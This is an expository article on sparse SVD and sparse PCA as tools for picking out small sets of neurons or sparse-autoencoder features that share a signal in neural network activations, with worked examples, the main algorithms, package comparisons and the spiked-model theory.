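# Sparse SVD and sparse PCA for finding small sets of neurons or features that share a signal

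## Activation matrices and the problem of choosing a few units

Sparse singular value decomposition (sparse SVD) and sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) are statistical methods that describe the dominant pattern in a table of numbers using only a few of its columns. Statisticians apply them to data with very many columns, such as gene-expression measurements, where a pattern that involves every gene is little help to a biologist who wants to know which genes to study. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem. They can record the thousands of numbers that a network computes at each layer, and they want to know which few of them carry a given signal. When they have recordings from several layers, or from several separately trained networks, they want to find the few units that carry the pattern the recordings share.

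### What the tables hold

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so its recorded activations form an activation matrix, X, with one row per token and one column per unit. For an image model, each row corresponds to an image.

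What counts as a unit depends on where in the network one records. Modern language models are nearly all transformers, and a transformer maintains a running vector at every token position, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers, work on one position at a time. If h is the residual stream at some position, and one leaves out a normalisation step, an MLP layer computes

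a = φ(W₁h + b₁), and then h_new = h + W₂a + b₂.

The entries of a are the layer's neurons. The function φ acts on each of them separately; a common choice sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neuron counts for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000.

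The columns of X can therefore be neurons or residual-stream coordinates. They can also be learned features, which usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ Dz. Standard training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries of z to zero. The columns of D are the features, and the values of z over many tokens form a new activation matrix with one column per feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reserves the word "feature" for a structure that also affects the model's behaviour. The looser usage, in which a feature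 is any direction that such a method learns, is safer here because it leaves open whether the direction affects behaviour.

An SAE limits how many features are active on any one token, whereas sparse PCA limits how many units contribute to a pattern across all the tokens. An SAE feature that fires on one token in a thousand may still be a direction that involves every coordinate of h.

### One pattern, two factors

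The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, in order of size. Keeping only the largest gives

X ≈ σ u vᵀ.

Here u has one number per token, v has one number per unit, both vectors have length 1, and σ is a positive number that sets the overall strength. The formula approximates the entry for token i and unit j as σuᵢvⱼ. So u describes where in the text the signal is high or low, and v describes which units follow the signal, how strongly and with what sign. The vector v is called the loading vector, and its support is the set of units with nonzero loadings.

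PCA is the same calculation done after subtracting each column's mean (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Among all vectors of length 1, v is the one that gives the combination Xv the largest variance. The share of variance that the pattern explains is σ² divided by the sum of all squared entries of the centred matrix. Flipping the signs of both u and v changes nothing, so the sign of a single loading has no meaning by itself. Variance depends on scale, so multiplying one column by 100 pulls the first component towards that column, whether or not it is related to the signal. For this reason, analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation, which yields different components, not just rescaled versions of the originals.

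### Two kinds of sharing

Suppose layers A and B of a network have three neurons each. A researcher runs both layers on a text of four tokens, then runs only layer A on a second text of three tokens. The numbers are invented and noise-free, and each column has a mean of zero within each text.

| Text | Token | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
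| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| First | 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| First | 4 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | | | |
| Second | 6 | −1 | 0 | −2 | | | |
| Second | 7 | −2 | 0 | −4 | | | |

In the first four rows, every active neuron in either layer follows the token pattern (2, 1, −1, −2), which scales to the unit vector u = (0.63, 0.32, −0.32, −0.63). The two layers share u but have different loading vectors. Layer A's is (0.45, 0, 0.89), with neurons A1 and A3 as its support, and layer B's is (0, 0.95, −0.32), with B2 and B3 as its support.

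In the columns of layer A, the second text produces a different token pattern, but neuron A3's activation still changes twice as much as A1's and in the same direction, while A2 stays inactive. The two recordings share v but have different u.

Statisticians have long made this distinction. *A structured overview of simultaneous component based data integration* (Van Deun, Smilde and colleagues, 2009) describes methods for both cases. When several tables have the same rows, as when chemists measure one set of bacterial fermentations with two instruments, the model has common scores (u, up to scale) and separate loadings for each table. When the tables have the same columns, as when psychologists measure the same variables in different groups, the model has common loadings and separate scores. Transposing the tables turns either case into the other, but Van Deun and colleagues warn that the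 results may differ.

For neural networks, the choice between sharing u and sharing v determines what a "shared set of units" can mean. Neuron 7 in one network has no special relation to neuron 7 in another, because reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. Recordings from separately trained models can therefore straightforwardly share only u, which gives one small set of units per model and a common signal between them. A shared v makes sense for recordings of one layer on different inputs. The residual stream of a single model is an in-between case, because its coordinates keep their identity from layer to layer and a researcher can line up both rows and columns.

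### Why ordinary PCA does not pick out a few units

In the toy table, the silent neurons have loadings of exactly zero, so PCA picks out the right neurons. In real recordings, which contain noise and many overlapping patterns, almost every loading is nonzero. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) describe the same problem with genes in *Super-sparse principal component analyses for high-throughput genomic data*. Biologists expect a tissue to express only some of its genes and a given process to involve even fewer, but PCA typically gives every gene a nonzero coefficient. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to poor estimation of the true loadings.

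Besides the problem of noise, PCA can blend separate patterns into one component. In *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023) construct a small table of three variables from two patterns of equal strength, one on variables 1 and 2 and the other on variables 2 and 3. The table's first loading vector is about (0.50, 0.71, 0.50). It explains two thirds of the variance and involves all three variables, although each pattern involves only two.

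Running PCA and then discarding the small loadings can select the wrong variables. Park and colleagues call this method rather arbitrary, and it fails in their example because the two smaller loadings are equal, and dropping both leaves only variable 2, which matches neither pattern. Sparse methods instead build the limit on nonzero loadings into the optimization problem, so the remaining loadings adjust to it, as the next section explains. The limit also reduces the variance explained. Jolliffe and Cadima describe winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere. The first ordinary component covers the Atlantic and, to a lesser extent, the Pacific, and explains 21% of the variance. A sparse version has zero loadings at many grid points, keeps essentially the Atlantic part, and explains 17%. Losing four percentage points seems worthwhile, at least in this example, for a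 pattern that one can name.

A shorter list is not always worth the loss in accuracy. Jolliffe and Cadima's other example has nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance, and its loadings all have the same sign because it measures the overall size of the tooth. Forcing most of those loadings to zero would give a shorter list but a worse description, since size affects all nine measurements. Similarly, a sparse method set to select five neurons will return five even if the signal is spread across more.

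"A few units" could also refer to either the weights or the loadings, which ordinary PCA does not distinguish. Park and colleagues separate the weights w, used to compute a score t = Xw, from the loadings p, which describe how closely each variable follows that score. In PCA both equal v. In sparse PCA they can differ, because a method can force zeros into the weights and leave the loadings dense, or the other way round. In a network, sparse weights would mean that a few neurons are enough to read the signal off, while sparse loadings would mean that the signal shows up in only a few neurons. A signal that thousands of neurons follow could well have sparse weights but not sparse loadings.

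### Sparsity depends on the axes

If layer A has a fourth neuron that is always silent, its loading vector is (0.45, 0, 0.89, 0). The same activations can be described in rotated coordinates, where each new coordinate is half the sum of the old four with some of the signs reversed. With one such choice of signs, the loading vector becomes (0.67, 0.67, −0.22, −0.22), so a pattern on two neurons becomes a pattern on all four coordinates. In general, a rotation R replaces X by XRᵀ and v by Rv, but leaves σ, the token pattern u and the share of variance unchanged. The support of v therefore depends on the choice of axes.

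So a search for a sparse v only makes sense where there is some reason to prefer the existing axes to rotated ones. For MLP neurons, the reason is that φ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating them before φ changes the computation. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues record activations just after the nonlinearity for this reason, and see no comparable reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, apart from quirks of optimisation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, describes the residual stream's rotational symmetry. In a transformer with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, rotating the stream leaves the model's function exactly unchanged if every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it, in every layer, is rotated to match.

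In practice, training breaks this symmetry. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes residual-stream axes whose statistics come to differ systematically from the rest, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. This probably doesn't justify sparse selection in the residual stream by itself, because a coordinate can have unusual statistics without representing anything in particular. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) looked for privileged axes throughout the transformer and found them in the MLP and attention branches but not in the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence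 covers only models from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards. If the hypothesis holds more widely, two such models could share every token pattern but have no matching supports among their residual-stream coordinates.

### When no small set of neurons exists

Even on the right axes, a signal may not be sparse. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron must help represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they point to work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. Polysemanticity is a problem for choosing neurons whichever explanation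 is right.

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that detect any of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together. Many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors on the test phrases. On a much wider sample of text, they also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the summed activations of three such neurons from one layer separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

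That result is encouraging because three neurons is a small set, but sparse PCA might not find them. Gurnee and colleagues had labels marking where the phrase occurred, while sparse PCA looks for variance without any labels. Other phrases presumably cause most of the variance in these three neurons, so the neurons could carry the signal without forming a dominant component.

A single component also fits some small sets poorly, because a pattern of the form σ u vᵀ requires units whose activations rise and fall together. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that together cover the category "athlete", but each responds to a different kind of athlete, and only one activates for any given athlete.

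The chance that a few neurons capture a signal appears to vary with depth. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the weights that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers rely on superposition much more than the rest, while the middle layers contain neurons that seem to respond only to a single broad context, such as French text or Go code. They also say it is extremely difficult to prove that such a neuron responds to nothing else.

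### Three claims to keep apart

If a method returns a short list of neurons, one might make three different claims about that list, and each requires separate evidence.

One is that the set explains variance. In the toy table, A1 and A3 account for all of the variance in layer A. Sparse PCA maximises explained variance, so a high figure on the data used for the fit is partly a result of the fitting.

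Another is that the set or its signal recurs. The same neurons might reappear on new text (a shared v), or other neurons in another layer or model might follow the same token pattern (a shared u). The second is weaker than it may sound, because two networks can encode the same signal quite differently. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where separately trained models arrive at similar computations, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find the strong form less well supported and the similarity measures behind it fragile.

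The last is that the model uses the set. No activation matrix can establish this. If the columns of W₂ that belong to A1 and A3 were all zero, the two neurons would have no effect on anything, but layer A's part of the table would look the same. A neuron that hardly varies can also have large output weights. Testing whether the model uses the neurons requires changing their activations and measuring the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with their French neurons, fixing one neuron at zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted French text. The prediction loss rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has more than forty times as many neurons.

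## How sparse SVD and sparse PCA choose variables

Take an activation matrix X with n tokens and p units, and subtract each column's mean. The covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n − 1) then holds the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair, and the combination Xv has variance vᵀSv. To find one sparse component, one has to

maximise vᵀSv subject to ‖v‖₂ = 1 and ‖v‖₀ ≤ k.

Here ‖v‖₂ is the length of v and ‖v‖₀ is the number of its nonzero entries. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2026) state the problem this way in *msPCA*, then describe their software for solving it. Without the limit k, the solution is the ordinary PCA loading vector, which is the leading eigenvector of S. Multiplying this vector by S only stretches it, by a factor (the eigenvalue) equal to the variance it explains.

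Because of the limit, we have to search for the right support. If we already knew it, we could delete all the other rows and columns of S and take the leading eigenvector of the remaining k × k matrix. The number of possible supports grows quickly, from six pairs among four units to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ sets of ten in a layer of 2,048 neurons. Checking all of those sets at a billion per second would take about 11 billion years. Practical methods therefore check only some of the supports, or replace the count ‖v‖₀ with something easier to handle.

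### Multiply, threshold, normalise

Most of these methods modify the power method, which computes a leading eigenvector. The power method starts with almost any vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by S and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually comes to dominate. With recorded activations, the multiplication first computes Xv, which gives every token a score, and then Xᵀ(Xv), which gives every unit a weight that depends on how closely it follows those scores.

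The sparse version adds one operation after the multiplication, usually soft-thresholding:

s(x, γ) = sign(x) · max(|x| − γ, 0).

This moves each entry towards zero by γ and sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value was smaller than γ. *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* (Guillemot, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) gives the ordinary and sparse loops in full, and the main difference between them is the thresholding.

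Suppose four units have the covariance matrix S = I + 4vvᵀ with v = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The identity matrix I represents independent noise of variance 1 in every unit, and 4vvᵀ is a shared pattern that is strong in units 1 and 2 and weak in units 3 and 4. The leading eigenvector is v, which explains 5 of the total variance of 8. Starting from v, the loop runs as follows.

1. Multiply by S: (3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5).
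2. Soft-threshold at 0.5: (3, 3, 0, 0).
3. Normalise: (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0).

The new vector has variance 1 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.92, so dropping half of the units reduces the component's variance by less than 2%. In a second round, multiplication gives (3.48, 3.48, 0.40, 0.40) and thresholding gives the same vector as before, so the loop has converged.

The truncated power method keeps the k largest entries in each round and sets the others to zero, so there is no γ to choose. This enforces the limit on ‖v‖₀ directly and doesn't shrink the entries it keeps. The method can stop at a support that isn't the best one, so Cory-Wright and Pauphilet's package restarts it from many random vectors and keeps the best result.

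### Making the tokens sparse as well

Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition, with applications to sparse principal components*, work with the data matrix instead of S and limit both factors of the pattern σuvᵀ. Their problem is

maximise uᵀXv subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖u‖₁ ≤ c₁ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ c₂.

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For a vector of length 1, it ranges from 1, when a single unit has all the weight, to √p, when all p units have equal weight. A vector with k equal loadings and zeros elsewhere has an L1 norm of √k. So a bound on the L1 norm roughly limits the number of units, but a vector with a few large loadings and many tiny ones can also satisfy it. In the four-unit example, the two-unit vector has an L1 norm of 1.41 and v has an L1 norm of 1.6, so any c₂ above 1.6 has no effect.

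This form is useful because each half of the problem has an exact solution. If v is fixed, Witten and colleagues prove that the best u is Xv after soft-thresholding and rescaling, with the threshold just high enough to meet the bound c₁. If u is fixed, the same holds for v and Xᵀu. The algorithm alternates between these two steps until u and v stop changing, then sets σ = uᵀXv. This doesn't guarantee the best pair, because each vector can be the best match for the other while a different pair is better.

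When the bounds on u and v are both active, the method is a sparse SVD and selects a few tokens and a few units. Without the bound on u, it becomes sparse PCA, which gives every token a score and keeps v sparse. A sparse u describes a signal that marks a rare phrase well, because that signal is present at only a few tokens, but it would cut off most of a signal such as "this text is in French" if much of the sample is French.

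Other penalties can be used when the signal is expected to have a different structure. Witten and colleagues simulated 12 tumour samples, each measured at 1,000 positions along a chromosome, and gave five of the samples extra DNA copies between positions 100 and 500. A penalty that also discouraged jumps between neighbouring positions recovered both the region and the five samples cleanly, but the L1 penalty alone did not. The same penalty on u might suit a network signal that stays active for a whole passage of text.

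### Sparse PCA as a regression

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, reach sparse components by a different route. They show that one can recover the first principal component by predicting each row of the data from a single weighted sum of its own entries. If xᵢ is the activation vector at token i, their criterion is

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − αβᵀxᵢ‖² + λ‖β‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁ subject to ‖α‖ = 1.

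The weights β compress each activation vector into one number, and α expands that number back into a full vector. When λ₁ is zero and λ is positive, the best β is proportional to the ordinary PCA loading vector. A positive λ₁ pushes entries of β to zero. Together, the two penalties form the elastic net, which statisticians had already used for ordinary regression. The squared penalty is included because the L1 penalty alone can select at most as many variables as there are rows, which is too few when the data have thousands of columns and under a hundred rows.

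The algorithm again alternates between two updates, starting with α equal to the ordinary loading vector. It solves an elastic-net regression for β, then sets α to XᵀXβ rescaled to length 1, and repeats. As λ grows without limit, the regression step becomes soft-thresholding of XᵀXα with a threshold of λ₁/2. With S in place of XᵀX and λ₁ = 1, the four-unit example gives the same first step as before.

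The elastic-net form makes only β sparse. In the example, the loop ends with β nonzero only for units 1 and 2, but α = (0.70, 0.70, 0.08, 0.08) is nonzero for all four. The short list of neurons that β selects is therefore not a list of all the neurons that follow the signal. Park and colleagues call β the weights and α the loadings, whereas Zou and colleagues call β the loadings.

Zou and colleagues also test whether their elastic-net method improves on simple thresholding, which computes ordinary PCA and keeps the largest loadings. They construct ten variables from three hidden factors of similar variance. Variables 1 to 4 follow the first factor, 5 to 8 follow the second, and 9 and 10 follow the third, which is mostly a copy of the second. In ordinary PCA, variables 9 and 10 have slightly larger first loadings (0.401) than variables 5 to 8 (0.395), so keeping the top four selects 9, 10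 and only two of variables 5 to 8. The elastic-net method correctly selects 5 to 8 and explains 40.9% of the variance, compared with 38.8% for thresholding. On real measurements of 16,063 genes, however, thresholding explained slightly more variance than the elastic-net method with the same number of genes, and the two selections differed by only about 2%. The sparse criterion seems most useful when variables from different patterns are highly correlated.

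The method's success was at first mostly empirical. Zhang, Yang and Xue (2022), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net*, note that it still had no known theoretical guarantees sixteen years after it was published, and they set out to provide them.

### Several sparse pairs at once

The loops so far produce one component at a time. *A Sparse SVD Method for High-dimensional Data* (Yang, Ma and Buja, 2011) estimates r components together, using a matrix V with one column for each component. Each round multiplies V by X, thresholds every entry of the result, and makes the columns orthogonal (perpendicular to each other), which gives U. It then does the same with Xᵀ and U to get a new V. Both U and V have sparse, orthogonal columns.

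Yang and colleagues define the method by its steps, without an overall quantity to maximise. They justify the steps with a model in which X is a simple pattern plus independent noise of equal size in every cell. They set each threshold near the largest value that noise alone would produce, and estimate that value from cells drawn at random from the part of the table that currently seems to contain no signal.

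### Convex and exact solvers

All of the loops above can end at a support that isn't the best. Convex methods avoid this by changing the problem. Let V now stand for the p × p matrix vvᵀ. Then vᵀSv is the sum of the products of matching entries in S and V, which is linear in V. Limiting v to k nonzero entries implies that the absolute values of V's entries add up to at most k. If we keep these conditions but no longer require V to come from a single vector, the problem becomes convex, so any local optimum is global. In 2007, d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed a relaxation of this kind, with a penalty on the entries of V, that seeks sparsity only in v.

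The solution may not correspond to any single v, and then one has to round it. Its objective value is still a useful upper bound, because relaxing the requirements cannot lower the maximum. Exact solvers typically use such bounds to avoid checking every support. They include or exclude one unit at a time, and abandon a partial choice once its upper bound falls below the value of the best solution found so far.

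The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since V has about four million entries for 2,048 neurons. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet say that the truncated power method often finds good solutions about a hundred times faster than methods that can certify an optimum. For exploring many layers, the truncated power method with restarts is probably the sensible choice, and a certificate is worth the wait only if a conclusion depends on having found the best set.

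### Choices that change the answer

If the columns aren't centred by subtracting their means, the loop works on roughly S + mmᵀ, where m is the vector of means. Suppose units 3 and 4 in the example have a mean of 3 and the other two have a mean of zero. The best pair is then units 3 and 4, with a score of 19.08 against 4.92 for units 1 and 2, although units 3 and 4 hardly vary together. This matters for neurons whose activations can't be negative, because any such neuron that ever fires has a positive mean. For the general decomposition, Witten and colleagues assume only that the whole table averages to zero, but they centre each column for sparse PCA.

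The scale of the columns affects which units a sparse method selects. If unit 3's values were ten times as large, the best pair would have to include it. Standardising prevents this, but it also gives a nearly silent neuron as much influence as a very active one. Software defaults differ, even within the msPCA package, where the function for several components standardises a data matrix by default and the function for one component does not.

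In the four-unit example, any threshold between about 0.4 and 3.4 selects the same two units, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps all four. Real data rarely have such a wide gap, so the rule for choosing the penalty largely determines how many units are selected. Witten and colleagues delete a random tenth of the table's entries, fit the model to the rest, and choose the bounds that best predict the deleted entries. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet recommend plotting explained variance against k, and Yang and colleagues base the choice on the noise level.

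Simulations by Yang and colleagues show how much this matters. They hid one weak pattern in a table with 1,024 rows and 2,048 columns. The noise had a sum of squares of about two million, and the pattern only 2,500. The penalized matrix decomposition returned a v with a median of 535 nonzero entries. LSHM, which repeats the same steps of soft-thresholding and normalising but sets its thresholds differently, returned 14, and the method of Yang and colleagues returned 18. The error in the recovered pattern, relative to the pattern's own size, was 0.33 for the penalized matrix decomposition, 0.17 for LSHM and 0.15 for their method. Ordinary SVD had an error of 2.22, which is worse than guessing a table of zeros. The noise was independent from cell to cell, as their method assumes, so their method may do worse on text.

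The result can depend on the starting point. If the four-unit loop starts from unit 3 alone, (0, 0, 1, 0), multiplication gives (0.28, 0.28, 1.04, 0.04). Thresholding at 0.5 leaves only the third entry, so the loop stays stuck at a component with a variance of 1.04. From the same start, the truncated power method reaches units 1 and 2 in three rounds with k = 2, but it also gets stuck with k = 1. Witten and colleagues suggest starting from the ordinary SVD vector, but Yang and colleagues object that this vector is unreliable when noise dominates. They first select the rows and columns with unusually large entries, using a test that limits the influence of isolated extreme values, and then run the SVD on that smaller table.

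### Removing one component to find the next

Most methods find a second component by subtracting the first, replacing X with X − σuvᵀ, and running the loop again. Statisticians call this deflation. It works perfectly for an ordinary SVD because the later vectors are automatically perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Sparse vectors don't have this property. In the four-unit example, deflation with the two-unit vector removes most of the shared pattern but leaves the part in units 3 and 4. The next sparse component is (0, 0, 0.707, 0.707), with a variance of 1.08. This component is the remainder of the only pattern in the data. The two components share no units, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.24. A researcher who found two such sets of neurons might wrongly conclude that the layer carries two signals.

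When the supports overlap, adding up the components' variances can also count the same variance twice. For example, the component (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) and a component containing only unit 1 have variances of 4.92 and 2.96. These add up to 98.5% of the total variance of 8, although units 1 and 2 together have only 74% of it. Zou and colleagues correct for this by counting, for each new component, only the part of its scores that the earlier components can't predict. This reduces the second component's variance from 2.96 to 0.50. They also apply the correction to Pitprops, a classic dataset of 13 measurements on 180 pieces of timber. For six components from SCoTLASS, an older sparse method, it lowers the combined share of the variance from 80.0% to 69.3%.

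Guillemot and colleagues prevent overlap by projecting the vector in each round of the loop onto the set of vectors that satisfy the length limit and the L1 bound and are perpendicular to all earlier ones. They can do this for u and v at the same time. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet instead find all the components together and penalize overlap, increasing the penalty each round until the overlap is almost zero.

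In ordinary PCA the loading vectors are perpendicular and the scores are uncorrelated, but sparse components generally can't satisfy both conditions, so one has to choose which to keep. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet compare the two options by looking for four components of ten stocks each in ten years of daily returns for 423 large American stocks, after removing the overall movement of the market. With perpendicular loadings, three of the components are separate groups of utility companies and the fourth is a group of property trusts. With uncorrelated scores, there is a single utility component, and the other three contrast housebuilders, health insurers and oil companies with other firms. The uncorrelated version explains much less variance. For neurons, uncorrelated scores would probably be the safer choice if the aim is to list different signals, since perpendicular loadings allow one signal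 to appear several times under different neurons.

### How the packages compare

Cory-Wright and Pauphilet compare their package with seven others on four datasets. The table below covers the four packages that let the user set the exact number of nonzero loadings in every component, when run on a data matrix. The car data have 11 measurements on 32 models, and the packages look for three components of four variables each. For Pitprops, they look for six components of four variables. Only the correlation matrix is available for Pitprops, so Cory-Wright and Pauphilet simulated 500 rows from it. The breast cancer data have 500 genes and 89 tumours, and the packages look for three components of 20 genes. The riboflavin data, from bacteria that produce vitamin B2, have 4,088 genes and 71 samples, and the packages look for two components of 20 genes.

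| Dataset | Package | Variance explained | Orthogonality violation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | msPCA | 82.9% | 0.0001 | 0.42 |
| | elasticnet | 75.4% | 0.117 | 0.19 |
| | mixOmics | 63.3% | 0.133 | 0.003 |
| | nsprcomp | 83.2% | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| Pitprops | msPCA | 80.1% | 0.0001 | 5.39 |
| | elasticnet | 79.0% | 0.322 | 0.17 |
| | mixOmics | 78.8% | 0.215 | 0.008 |
| | nsprcomp | 80.0% | 0.626 | 0.023 |
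| Breast cancer | msPCA | 9.3% | 0.0001 | 13.4 |
| | elasticnet | 4.3% | 0.021 | 0.90 |
| | mixOmics | 7.7% | 0 | 0.031 |
| | nsprcomp | 8.4% | 0 | 0.027 |
| Riboflavin | msPCA | 0.8% | 0 | 1.60 |
| | elasticnet | 0.4% | 0 | 5.95 |
| | mixOmics | 0.6% | 0 | 0.24 |
| | nsprcomp | 0.9% | 0 | 0.35 |

The orthogonality violation adds up the absolute inner products between pairs of loading vectors, so zero means they are all perpendicular. The variance column adds the variances of the components, so it can count variance twice where the violation is large. On Pitprops, nsprcomp matches msPCA's variance but has a violation of 0.626, so the tie is misleading. The Python library scikit-learn, which Cory-Wright and Pauphilet also tested, has a reported variance of 89.5% on the same data, above the 87.7% of ordinary PCA. Six perpendicular components can't explain more variance than ordinary PCA does,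 so the excess must come from counting variance twice where components overlap.

On the two gene datasets the violations mostly disappear, because components that each use twenty genes out of hundreds or thousands can easily use different ones. On the breast cancer data, msPCA explains 9.3% of the variance, compared with 8.4% for nsprcomp, but takes about 500 times as long. Each figure comes from a single run, and the running times exclude tuning. msPCA's developers ran the comparison, though their table includes cases where msPCA performs worse.

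The riboflavin figures are close to the maximum possible for components this sparse, although ordinary PCA's two components explain 47.8% of the variance. After standardising, each gene contributes 1 to the total variance of 4,088, so a component with 20 genes can explain at most 20, even if the genes are perfectly correlated. Two components can therefore explain at most 0.98%. The same limit applies to neurons. Ten standardised neurons from a layer of 2,048 can explain at most 0.49% of the layer's variance, so a tiny percentage doesn't by itself show that the method chose badly.

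Activation matrices, unlike gene data, usually have far more rows than columns. When they do, computing S once and then working only with S takes less computation. When columns far outnumber rows, working with the data matrix can be much faster. On the riboflavin data, msPCA took 72 seconds with the 4,088 × 4,088 correlation matrix and 1.6 seconds with the data matrix.

### Penalties that distort the pattern

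Bauer (2025), in *Beyond Regularization*, objects to forcing loadings to zero at all. If the penalty is too strong, the sparse vector can be far from the population loading vector, the one that unlimited data would give, and the variance attributed to it will be wrong too. In the four-unit example, the error is mild for the two-unit vector, which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with v (1 would mean the same direction). The error is severe with k = 1, where the best vector is unit 1 or unit 2 alone, the similarity falls to 0.7, and the variance falls from 5 to 2.96.

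Bauer's alternative, inherently sparse PCA, looks for zeros already in the covariance matrix. It assumes that the variables fall into blocks, with no correlation between variables from different blocks. Each population loading vector can then be confined to one block. The method identifies the blocks, runs PCA within each one, and sets all loadings outside that block to zero. The user doesn't choose k, and loading vectors from different blocks are automatically perpendicular.

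In Bauer's simulations, with 100 observations of 10,000 variables in 10 to 50 blocks, this method gave the most accurate loadings when it was given the true blocks. It was still more accurate than a dense method when the number of blocks was set to half the true number. Results were much worse when the penalized matrix decomposition determined the blocks, because it tended to select high-variance variables from several blocks together. None of the five simulated methods used the block-detection procedure that Bauer recommends for real data, so the best result is an upper limit on what a user could expect.

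The results on real data are mixed. In prostate tumour data with 12,600 genes, the method found a block of 219 genes that held 66.8% of the variance, which is possible because Bauer didn't standardise the genes. Its first loading vector had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary one. In lymphoma data, the first two components used 1,901 of 4,026 genes, too many to count as a small set.

In the four-unit example, every pair of units has some covariance, so the units form a single block and inherently sparse PCA would return v itself, with all four loadings. That is the better answer if loadings of 0.1 are worth knowing about. The neurons of a real layer may well form a single block too. If many features share neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, few groups of neurons will be completely uncorrelated with the rest.

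## When one matrix reveals the right variables: the mathematical results

In the four-unit example, we knew the covariance matrix exactly. Researchers who record activations can only estimate it from a finite number of tokens, and the estimate includes chance correlations between unrelated units. A sparse method may select those units instead of the right ones. Statisticians have worked out how many rows of data it takes to avoid this, at least for idealised data that follow the spiked model.

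### The spiked model and its assumptions

The simplest version has one pattern and n rows of p variables. Row i is

xᵢ = √b gᵢ v + eᵢ.

Here v is the unit-length loading vector, and gᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that sets how strongly the pattern is present in row i. The constant b is the pattern's variance, and eᵢ is the noise, with variance 1 in every variable. The covariance matrix is I + bvvᵀ, and the four-unit example has this form with b = 4. The name comes from the eigenvalue 1 + b, which stands out like a spike above the others, all equal to 1.

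The model makes these assumptions:

- The rows are independent, so the signal and noise in one row carry no information about those in another.
- The noise is independent across variables, so any correlation between two variables comes from the pattern.
- The noise has the same variance in every variable, so a variable with extra variance must take part in the pattern.
- The loading vector is truly sparse, with k nonzero entries and exact zeros everywhere else.

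Most proofs also assume that the signal and the noise are normally distributed. Some results relax parts of the model. *High-dimensional analysis of semidefinite relaxations for sparse principal components* (Amini and Wainwright, 2009) lets the noise be correlated among variables outside the support, provided that its variance is at most 1 in every direction and nearly the same in all of them. *Sparse principal component analysis and iterative thresholding* (Ma, 2013) allows several patterns at once. If two patterns have the same variance, every mixture of their loading vectors explains the same amount of variance, so the covariance matrix doesn't determine the individual vectors. Ma therefore mainly estimates the space that the patterns span.

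### Ordinary PCA with too many variables

An estimate is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of rows, n, grows. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone and Lu, 2004) proves that, for a pattern of fixed strength, ordinary PCA is consistent only if p/n goes to zero, where p is the number of variables. If p grows in proportion to n, the angle between the estimated and true loading vectors does not go to zero, because each variable adds a little noise to the estimated vector and these errors add up to a fixed amount. If p/n goes to zero, the angle shrinks in proportion to √(p/n).

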